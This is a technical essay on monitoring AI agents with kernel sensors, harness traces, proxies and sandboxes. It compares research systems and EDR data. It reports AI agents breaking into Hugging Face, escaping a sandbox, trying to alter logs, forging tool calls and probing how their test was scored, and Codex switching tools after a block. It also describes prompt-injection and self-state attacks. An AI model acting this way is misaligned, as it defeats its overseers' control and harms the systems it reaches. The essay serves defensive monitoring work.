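Even if the agent can't switch off the kernel sensor, the sensor's list of 404 deletion requests doesn't show whether the user wanted "shop-photos" deleted. Several research systems from 2025 and 2026 try to determine this by linking kernel events to the conversation that led to them.

### Identical records of different requests

Suppose two people run the same agent on identical computers. Anna asks it to delete the folder "shop-photos" because she has moved the photographs elsewhere. Ben asks it to tidy the folder "shop", but the agent mistakes the neighbouring "shop-photos" for a leftover and deletes it. In both cases the agent starts a shell, the shell starts `rm`, and `rm` makes the same 404 requests to the kernel in the same order. Apart from times and process numbers, the two kernel records can be identical, so no method that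 uses only these records can approve Anna's deletion and flag Ben's.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent receives an instruction to delete a file. The deletion is legitimate if the file's owner asked for it and an attack if the instruction came from an untrusted document.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much system records help when an attacker corrupts an agent's own files. Many agents keep their memory, instructions and settings in files that they must sometimes update, so an attacker who controls the agent can corrupt these files using the agent's ordinary permissions. The researchers compared 21 runs in which an attack changed such a file with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. In all 42, the records identified the file and traced the change to the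 agent, but this information was the same for attacks and legitimate updates.

### How AgentSight joins the two records

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues published in August 2025, collects the conversation and the system activity separately and then joins them:

1. An eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, in libraries such as OpenSSL. It copies the agent's messages to the model before encryption and the model's replies after decryption.
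2. Other eBPF programs record when the agent and its descendants start programs, open files and connect to the network.
3. An ordinary program outside the kernel matches system events to the model's replies. It uses process ancestry, closeness in time (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both a reply and a system call.
4. A second language model receives the joined record, with instructions to act as a security analyst. It returns an explanation and a confidence score.

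In Ben's case, the model's reply contains a command to delete "shop-photos". A moment later, a descendant of the agent starts `rm` with that folder's name, so all three signals match. The record also contains Ben's request, because the harness sends the conversation to the model. The second model can therefore detect that Ben never mentioned the folder. It could still be wrong about what he agreed to, as the reviewers in Claude Code's auto mode sometimes are.

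Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks. It added 3.4% to the time for examining a project, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. They ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without, and a model's response time varies from run to run, so the true overhead could be somewhat higher or lower.

Zheng and colleagues staged a prompt injection, and the second model classified the agent's actions, with high confidence, as inconsistent with its stated goal. In another case, the second model identified an agent that was stuck repeating a web search with the same mistake. These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often the second model misses an attack or flags harmless work.

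Detecting some harmful actions doesn't require a second model. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed rules to system calls to detect things an agent must never do, such as reading private keys. Its general rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no alerts in 50 harmless runs. But a fixed rule about deletions would treat Anna and Ben alike.

### What the conversation record depends on

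AgentSight reads the conversation in user space, inside the agent's own process, so it has to find whichever encryption library the agent's developers chose for the messages. The kernel record doesn't depend on the agent's software in this way, because every local file operation passes through the kernel.

According to AgentSight's documentation, Claude Code and Gemini CLI use encryption libraries built into their program files. A sensor that attaches only to the system's shared library would therefore record none of their messages. AgentSight finds the built-in library automatically when it launches the agent, but a user who attaches it to a running copy of Claude Code has to supply the program's location. If the sensor misses the library, AgentSight still records kernel events but not the conversation. The owner could detect this by checking for connections to the model's provider that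 have no matching messages.

Zheng and colleagues say AgentSight observes at "tamper-proof boundaries", which is too strong for both the conversation record and the kernel record. Code running in the agent's process may be able to interfere with the conversation record, as malware has done with EDR hooks. Ransomware attackers with administrator rights have also disabled kernel sensors.

*Agent-Warden*, a kernel monitor from September 2026, is more careful, because its developers list a trusted kernel among their assumptions.

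### Effects that come hours later

Now suppose Ben asks the agent to arrange a nightly cleanup. His computer already has a cleanup program that deletes the folders on a list, so the agent writes the list. At two in the morning, the system's scheduler starts the cleanup program, which reads the list and deletes the folders.

AgentSight would probably miss the connection. The cleanup program isn't a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight discards its events. Even if AgentSight kept them, the delay would be far longer than half a second. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out both problems in *AgentLoupe* and add that matching text can suggest, but not prove, that two events involve the same file.

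Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe avoid these problems by attaching information to the file itself. When another program uses the file, the sensor can connect that program to the agent, no matter how much time has passed.

### Agent-Warden's four rules

Agent-Warden gives processes and files a mark, which means that the agent may have influenced them. The agent's own process has the mark from the start, and it spreads by four rules:

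1. When a marked process starts another process, the new one inherits the mark.
2. When a marked process successfully writes to a file, the file receives the mark.
3. When a process successfully reads a marked file, the process receives the mark.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark.

Renaming a file doesn't remove its mark. In the cleanup example, suppose the list contains only temporary folders, so nothing goes wrong. The rules apply as follows:

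| Event | Rule | What receives the mark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts a shell | 1 | The shell |
| The shell writes the list under a temporary name | 2 | The list |
| The shell starts `mv`, which gives the list its final name | 1 | `mv` (the list keeps its mark) |
| At night, the cleanup program reads the list | 3 | The cleanup program |
| The cleanup program starts `rm` | 1 | `rm` |
| The cleanup program ends | 4 | The scheduler that started it |

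If the list had included "shop-photos" by mistake, the owner could follow the marks from `rm` back through the list to the agent. Agent-Warden doesn't track deletions, so another sensor would have to record the names of the photographs.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of the fourth rule. The rule is meant to track short-lived programs, but it marks the parent even if the parent used nothing the child produced. Once the scheduler is marked, the first rule passes the mark to every job the scheduler starts, including jobs unrelated to the agent.

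Agent-Warden's developers tested a similar chain, in which an independent script read a file that the agent's script had written and renamed. They ran the test 30 times for each combination of two software versions and two processor types, and Agent-Warden reconstructed the chain every time. This shows that the software follows its rules reliably in a scenario its developers designed, but not how many false connections it would make on a busy computer.

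Agent-Warden can also miss links. It keeps a file's mark in memory, so a restart at midnight would erase the mark on Ben's list before the cleanup program read it. It also doesn't track data that programs exchange through pipes, network connections or shared memory.

### AgentLoupe's numbered labels

Agent-Warden's mark shows that an agent was involved but not which request led to the action. AgentLoupe, which Bao and colleagues presented around the start of October 2026, uses numbered labels instead. It reads the agent's encrypted traffic much as AgentSight does, and creates a new number when the agent sends the model a new, independent prompt.

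The process that sent the prompt passes this label to the processes it starts, the files it writes and the network connections it uses. A process that later opens or runs a labelled file receives the file's label. Each logged event includes the label, so an investigator can look up the prompt that started the chain.

If Ben's request for a nightly cleanup were labeled 17, the list would get the same label. The cleanup program would get the label when it opened the list and pass it to `rm`. An investigator could then match the record of `rm` starting to Ben's request and see that he had asked for a cleanup of "shop" only.

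Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. In one, an agent set up a scheduled job that later connected to an attacker. In the other, an instruction saved to a file in one session affected a separate session. AgentLoupe traced each attack back to the original exchange with the model, and a language model that analysed the records identified the danger. Two cases are too few to estimate how often AgentLoupe would succeed.

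### When labels spread to everything

Researchers who trace the history of files and processes have long had trouble with tracing systems that wrongly connect large numbers of harmless items to an attack. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) calls this problem "dependence explosion". *HADES* (2024) explains that it happens with long-running programs because the system treats everything a program has received as a possible cause of everything it produces afterwards. If a text editor reads 100 files and then saves 20, there are 2,000 possible connections, most of which may be false.

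A sensor could avoid this by following the data inside each program. According to the 2020 survey, that makes programs run two to ten times slower, or worse. A faster method divides a program's work into units, such as one round of its main loop, and connects only events within the same unit.

AgentLoupe similarly starts a new label with each independent prompt. If the agent has read a file with an older label, AgentLoupe records a link between the two labels but keeps their events separate. It also prevents an older label from replacing a newer one and stops labels from passing between sessions. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that labels could still spread too far and that they have not measured how many labels are wrong or missing.

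### What the linking costs

Bao and colleagues also ran AgentSight in their overhead test, so its figures there are directly comparable with AgentLoupe's:

| System | Workload | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Three coding tasks, five runs each | 1.7% to 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | The same tasks and number of runs | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Artificial bursts of process and file activity, 90 rounds | 0.2% to 3.5% |

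AgentLoupe added 0% to 3.1% overhead when it didn't pass labels between files and processes, so label passing accounted for most of its overhead, especially during compiling. Agent-Warden's lower figures come from a different workload, so they don't show that it is more efficient. None of the three systems' developers reported how many events were lost during the timed runs, so lost events could account for part of the low overhead.

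### Turning the request into rules beforehand

Another option is to ask the user before the agent starts. In *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a person chooses what the agent may do with each file or folder on a list. "Allow" adds no restriction, "deny" blocks access and deletion, and a third setting lets the agent read the file but then stops it from sending data over the network. A model can suggest settings, but the person decides. The agent's program can't start until the kernel has the rules.

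If Ben had chosen "deny" for "shop-photos", the kernel would have stopped the agent from deleting the photographs, whichever program it used. Anna could have chosen "allow". But ContractWarden doesn't protect anything outside the list, and Ben might not have thought to include a folder that had nothing to do with his request.

ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of its developers' 19 security tests. On tests that accessed files very intensively, it added about 12% to 13% to running time in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical computer. Unlike Agent-Warden, it doesn't pass restrictions from a child process to its parent when the child ends. It can still spread restrictions too widely through files, because it doesn't check which data a program used.

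Many projects already have written rules for agents, but a kernel sensor can't apply most of them directly. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 rules about files or system activity. Of these, 73.6% depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. For example, enforcing "run the full test suite before committing" requires knowing which command runs the tests.

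ActPlane has an agent work out these details and write rules that the kernel then enforces. The agent can add restrictions but can't weaken rules loaded before it started. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, rules that an agent wrote and ActPlane loaded in advance prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them. This approach still depends on the rule writer's understanding, so an agent that believed "shop-photos" was a leftover would have no reason to write a rule protecting it.

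### Testing whether both records help

The case for kernel sensors assumes that their records are enough to judge a program's behaviour. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this most directly for AI agents in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some containing attacks, and gave ten detectors the system calls, the application's records (the conversation and the descriptions of the agent's tools), or both.

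Their score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen malicious session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The better source depended on the attack, as two examples show:

| Attack | Application records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
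| Material the agent looks up contains a planted reference | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

The conversation contained no trace of the copied credentials, while the planted reference affected text and left little sign in the system calls.

All ten detectors did best with both sources when they had examples of the same kinds of attack to learn from, and seven did best with both on unfamiliar kinds. However, the highest score on unfamiliar attacks, 0.922, came from a language model that received only a summary of the system calls, so kernel records can be enough to recognise many attacks. The study didn't include cases like Ben's, in which the system calls are ordinary and the action is wrong only because he didn't ask for it.

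### How ordinary EDR copes with agents

EDR products already collect many of these events, but their makers wrote the detection rules for human intruders and malware. Falco's default rules scored 0.572 on unfamiliar attacks in King and colleagues' test, little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues found that Falco raised an alarm in 21 of 60 harmless agent runs, and that a detector that looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls did so in 58.

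Security companies report similar problems among their customers. Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* covers one week in June 2026. Rules against stealing credentials made up 56.2% of the rule hits that blocked agents' activity that week, counted by machines affected. One common cause was a browser automation tool that decrypted saved browser data. In another case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows tool that intruders also use. When Sophos's software blocked this, Codex tried variations and then switched to another such tool. An intruder might well do the same, although Codex was only trying to install Python.

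Sophos calls its data a short first look. It plans to adjust some rules for agents but thinks others should stay as they are, because exposing stored passwords is risky whether or not anyone intends harm.

The security company Intezer has published the most detailed figures on alert volumes. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reports that about 73,000 of the 16.9 million alerts that Intezer reviewed, or 0.43%, involved AI tools. Intezer classified these as follows:

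| Type of alert | Share of AI-related alerts |
|---|---|
| Legitimate activity that set off a rule | 94.1% |
| Unsafe use, such as an agent running with its permission prompts switched off | 5.8% |
| Real attack | 0.02% |

The last row amounts to about 15 alerts. According to Fishbein, the confirmed attacks included phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, and none came from an organisation's own agent. When attacks are this rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. In one case, security products reported Anthropic's genuine installer for Claude Desktop as ransomware.

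Fishbein writes that AI-related alerts rose almost eightfold (by 685%) between February and June 2026, but also gives an 18-fold rise over six months in the same article and doesn't explain the difference. All these figures come from Intezer, which sells automated alert handling. Any attack that Intezer mistook for ordinary work would count as legitimate activity in the table.

Other vendors are adding the missing context to their products. *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the security company's product chief as saying that ordinary EDR can't see what happens inside agent platforms. Corde says SentinelOne's new product connects each prompt to the actions that follow, which AgentSight also does. These are the vendor's claims about its own product, not test results.

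Process ancestry can help even without the prompt. The security company Elastic describes a developer's Mac that produced many noisy alerts related to AI tools. Investigators traced the activity under the coding agent's process and combined the relevant alerts into one sequence, which included programs set to start automatically. Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, partly because this makes their activity easier to separate from the user's.

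## Placing sensors together, and the actions that no sensor on the machine records

Separating an agent's processes from the user's helps only with actions on the same machine. If the owner of the web shop keeps the 400 photographs with an online storage service and the agent deletes them there, the local kernel can record which process opened the encrypted connection, the address at the other end and how much data passed, but not the deletions.

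### Records of a remote action

Three other records may exist, and different people control them:

| Record | What it can contain about the photographs | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness trace | The user's request, the tool call and its arguments | Whoever administers the harness, and sometimes the user |
| Network proxy log | The connection to the storage service, and the request itself if the proxy decrypts traffic | Whoever runs the proxy |
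| Service's audit log | The deletions, with the time and the account | The service provider |

The harness has the request in readable form because it handles the tool call before encryption. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, all events that follow from one prompt share an identifier, so an investigator can collect them. According to Anthropic, the events also record whether a person, a setting or a hook approved each tool call. But the trace contains only what the service sent back. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, a tool call that ends in an error leaves no record of its output. If the service deleted 200 photographs and then failed, the trace might not show how many it had deleted.

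A proxy is a program that relays network traffic. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the proxy built into Claude Code's sandbox checks only the server's name and doesn't decrypt the traffic. It can therefore distinguish the storage service from an unknown website, but not a download from a deletion. An organisation can replace it with its own proxy that decrypts and logs every request.

A proxy can also hold the credentials. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a git proxy that checks what the agent is sending, for example that it goes to the permitted branch, and only then attaches the real credential. An agent that bypassed this proxy would reach the service without the credential it needs.

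Only the service's audit log records the effect. It usually identifies an account, so if the agent uses the owner's account, the log can't show whether the agent or the owner deleted the photographs. Giving the agent its own account solves this. The owner still depends on what the provider chooses to record and how long it keeps the records.

Claude Code can attach the current trace's identifier to its requests to remote tools. A service that stores this identifier could link each deletion to the prompt behind it, but the service's developers have to build that in.

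### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows how much each party could reconstruct from its own records.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in its own security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published four days before anyone connected the intrusion to OpenAI, described an analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events but said the model behind the agents was still unknown. According to a later account quoted by the security writer Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face obtained these events by recovering some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used and matching them with the logs of its own platform.

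OpenAI made the connection on July 20. According to OpenAI, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account the agents had used. Neither company could have made the connection from its own logs alone.

The fullest public account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of a server's cache where the agents had left messages for each other. The copy contained over 70,000 messages and files. By tracing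 messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could follow a plan from one agent to the next.

Hugging Face had inferred from its records of the attack that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. This is a real example of the semantic gap, since the platform's logs supported a reasonable but apparently mistaken account of the motive.

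The investigators' records had several gaps:

- **Times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.
- **Missing parts.** Most transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, partly because containers had been reset, and some ended early. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.
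- **Other channels.** The agents also communicated in places that the copied cache didn't include, though METR thinks this was a small share.
- **False entries.** Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately made to look like something else. Those that METR found were small experiments and easy to notice.

METR tested the completeness of the transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and searching them for the action that wrote each message. Anyone with two records of the same activity can use this method to estimate what one record is missing, as long as the other didn't lose the same events.

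Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents changed some action logs they could reach, but the transcripts didn't come from those logs. OpenAI likewise found no attempt that affected the logs its monitors read. Agents did try to change logs, and the ones the monitors read were protected by their position.

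### Sending records away promptly

METR was less sure about the messages. By July 19 the agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held the cache, and OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR saw no successful deletion and thinks significant changes are unlikely, but it can't rule them out. Hourly copies on a separate system would have settled the question for everything before the last copy.

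The same applies to an agent on a laptop. A log in the user's home folder belongs to the user, so the agent can delete it, by mistake or otherwise. Records in a disposable container disappear with the container. The safest arrangement is to send each record within seconds to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change or delete old ones. The agent may be able to read the credential used for sending, so that credential should only allow adding entries. An attacker could still use it to add false ones.

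Sending events to a collector can fail for ordinary reasons. Codex sends events in batches and sends the remainder when it shuts down, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, so a session that ends abruptly could lose the last batch. Codex also can't send anything to an outside collector while its network access is off, which is the default for local use. An administrator who wants both isolation and a remote log has to permit connections to the collector alone. In Claude Code, an organisation can use a script to supply the collector's credentials, and if that script fails, no events reach the collector until it works again.

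### What a sandbox adds to the record

A sandbox around "shop" would refuse the deletion of "shop-photos", which would otherwise look like ordinary file operations. Refusals are rare enough for someone to look at them. Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands that the agent runs and every process they start, so it would refuse the deletion whether it came from `rm` or from a script.

A refusal shows that a program tried to cross the boundary but not why. Ordinary builds and tests also try to cross it, and Anthropic advises users to review these attempts to learn what Claude needs. The agent's next step is usually more informative. When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code includes the server's name in the command's result, and the agent may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the user decides in manual mode, the classifier decides in auto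 mode, and nobody decides if the user has switched prompts off. An owner who finds a refusal should therefore check whether the command was retried and who, if anyone, approved the retry. An organisation can also disable such retries.

The harness may not record every refusal. When the kernel refuses a file operation, the program gets an error but may carry on without printing anything. A kernel sensor that records the results of system calls would still capture the refusal. Codex can also export each decision its proxy makes to allow or block a network connection.

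Both companies state limits that affect where else a sensor is needed:

- Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on Windows itself, only in a Linux environment there. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, though an administrator can make it exit instead.
- The agent's file tools, its hooks and the tool servers it starts run outside the sandbox. Putting the whole of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program covers them too, according to Anthropic.
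- Sandboxed commands can by default read most files on the computer, so the sandbox protects the photographs from deletion but doesn't keep passwords secret unless the owner blocks access to them.
- Permission to contact a large site such as GitHub leaves a way for data to leave, because the built-in proxy doesn't inspect what the agent sends there.
- Codex's sandbox is on by default, with no network access and changes limited to the workspace. OpenAI describes its log export as a complement to the sandbox and approvals, and doesn't present it as a replacement.

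### Comparing the harness with the kernel

Someone with both a harness trace and a kernel record can check one against the other. Each local tool call should have a matching process or file operation, and each process that descends from the harness should trace back to a tool call.

| In the harness trace | In the kernel record | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Matching activity | Both sensors worked |
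| Tool call | Nothing | A remote tool, a call that a gate refused, lost kernel records or a stopped sensor |
| Nothing | Activity under the harness | A helper program, tracing switched off, or an action that bypassed the tools |
| Nothing | Nothing | No activity, an action elsewhere, or a failure of both sensors |

If the trace contains a command to list "shop-photos" and the kernel recorded 404 deletions, one record is wrong or incomplete, and the owner should find out which. Comparing the two kinds of record would have helped with the false entries in METR's transcripts. One entry showed a command that should have paused for a while but returned immediately. A more careful forgery would have left no such sign, but a kernel sensor the agents couldn't reach would have recorded the program that really ran.

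Many mismatches have harmless causes. Claude Code starts hooks, tool servers and small helper programs, none of which corresponds to a tool call. A large build can overrun the kernel sensor's buffer. An organisation therefore has to learn which differences are normal before it treats the rest as findings. It also needs accurate clocks on both sides to match events.

A similar check can reveal missing telemetry. Claude Code can send a count when each session starts. If EDR recorded that Claude Code started on 50 laptops but only 45 sent this count, five are running without working telemetry. Developers, or the settings file of a project they download, can switch some signals off unless the administrator has locked the setting. Events within a session are also numbered in order, so a gap in the numbers suggests missing events, although there is no gap if only the last few are lost.

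OpenAI (2026) describes how its own security team combines the records. When an endpoint security alert shows that Codex did something unusual, a separate AI agent reads the Codex logs, including the user's request, the approvals and any network decisions, and gives its analysis to the security team. The team uses the analysis to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that needs a response. OpenAI doesn't say how often the analysis is wrong.

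### The positions compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence for each position, and they assume a well-configured sensor. The last two rows cover the remote actions that the three layers on the machine don't record.

| Position | Coverage | Fidelity | Meaning | Tamper resistance | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command layer, in the harness | Every tool call, but not what a script does | Text before the shell rewrites it | High, with the conversation at hand | Medium: a separate process, but often the same account | High: few events |
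| Runtime layer, in the interpreter | Only programs that have the sensor | Code or values just before use | Medium | Low against code in the same process | Depends on the host program |
| Kernel layer | Local operations at the points it watches | High if it reads the kernel's own copy | Low | High unless the agent has administrator rights | Can lose records under load |
| Network proxy | Traffic that has to pass through it | Server name, or full content if it decrypts | Low to medium | High if it runs outside the sandbox | High: few events |
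| Remote service's log | Actions on that service | The effect itself | Low: an account and an operation | High unless the agent administers the service | Set by the provider |

No position does well on all five. Sensors in the harness and the kernel complement each other best, because the harness sensor records the request, the kernel sensor records the local effect, and they fail for different reasons. Adding a runtime sensor to those two helps mainly when the owner needs the text of code that a script generated while running.

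### A developer's laptop

On a laptop, the agent runs under the owner's account, alongside years of personal files. Most of the likely harm comes from overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. A sandbox around shell commands is the best first step because it would have saved "shop-photos", and its refusals come with no extra work. Files inside "shop" still need version control or a backup.

The harness trace is the next most useful record. It produces little data, and with content logging on it includes the request and the command, which are usually enough to explain a mistake. For someone working alone, a separate kernel sensor is hard to justify because it would mostly confirm what the trace already shows.

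An organisation with EDR on its laptops already pays for a kernel record, but it should check that the product records deletions and that agents run without administrator rights. The record is worth its cost against prompt injection, when the agent may run an attacker's code and the harness trace contains only the script's name. Blocking access to stored passwords matters more here than adding another sensor, because a record can only show the theft of a password that has already left the machine.

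On Windows, a Claude Code user who wants the sandbox has to work in the Linux environment, but Codex has a sandbox for Windows itself. AMSI is already part of Windows and is worth leaving on, but adding audit hooks to every copy of Python would be a lot of work for little protection against accidents.

### A disposable container

Suppose the same agent works in a container that holds a copy of "shop", and the owner deletes the container after each task. A mistaken deletion inside it wastes only a few minutes, so recording file operations there is of little use against accidents. The serious harm comes from what leaves the container, such as a stolen credential, bad code sent to the shared project, or an attack on another machine.

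The first sensor to add is therefore a network proxy outside the container. It should allow connections only to a short list of servers and log every decision. Keeping the real credentials in the proxy limits what a prompt injection can steal. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

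A kernel sensor on the host is also more useful here than on a laptop, because the agent normally can't reach it and filtering by container keeps the overhead low. It can show what an unfamiliar package did when the agent installed it. If the agent runs in a virtual machine with its own kernel, the host's sensor doesn't record the individual processes inside, so the owner also needs a sensor in the virtual machine and should trust that one less.

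Permitted services need monitoring too. The agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped their sandbox through an internal service that it was meant to use. OpenAI has since restricted such services, put two independent layers of network control around high-risk work, and begun adding sensors on the host machines. All records have to leave the container before its owner deletes it.

### A hosted agent with only remote tools

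The customer cannot monitor the kernel when an agent runs on a provider's computers and works through email, a calendar and online storage. Even a sensor in that kernel would show encrypted connections. A sensor on the user's laptop records at most the conversation with the provider, so buying one to monitor this agent would waste money.

The useful records are the tool calls, with their arguments, and the services' audit logs. Comparing these two takes the place of comparing harness and kernel records. If the agent's trace contains one request to delete an album and the storage service's log shows 400 deletions under the agent's account, the two records are consistent. Deletions under that account with no matching request suggest a stolen credential or an incomplete trace.

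The customer has to set up telemetry for cloud sessions separately. Anthropic notes that settings on users' devices don't configure it, and that the sessions can reach the collector only if their network rules permit it. Anyone who uses a cloud environment can read its variables, so a collector's credential shouldn't be stored there. When Claude works in a shared channel, it acts under the organisation's identity, and the user fields in the telemetry don't reliably show who made the request, so the name has to come from the channel's history.

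The main dangers are misjudged consent and prompt injection, because the agent reads messages from strangers and can act on the user's accounts. A gate is more useful than any sensor for actions that the service can't undo, such as sending an email. If the service keeps deleted files for 30 days, the owner has time to read the log and restore the photographs.

### The case against more sensors

Each sensor collects material that the owner then has to protect. Prompts can contain source code, passwords and private remarks, and a proxy that decrypts traffic can read all of them. OpenTelemetry and OpenAI both advise organisations not to log prompts by default, but OpenAI logs them on its own staff's machines because they explain why the agent acted. A kernel sensor on a laptop also records what the person does unless someone limits it to the agent's processes. Deleting the records sooner reduces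 the risk, but the evidence may then be gone when a problem comes to light months later.

Storing records costs less than reading them. Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, such as overlooking a large part of the data. Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because the logs contained real attacks, so the company switched to a model on its own computers. An organisation that plans to have AI read its records should test the AI on them before an incident.

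The strongest evidence against simply adding sensors is a case in which the existing ones worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders correctly traced it to agents in a test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected server offline and fixed the weakness it had found. The tests resumed on July 7, before the people in charge of incident response had understood why the agents' messages to each other mattered.

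More sensors might still have helped. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, about a monitor it has improved since the incident. The alert would also have helped only if the team had acted on it, and in June the team did not. OpenAI has therefore changed its response procedure too, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.
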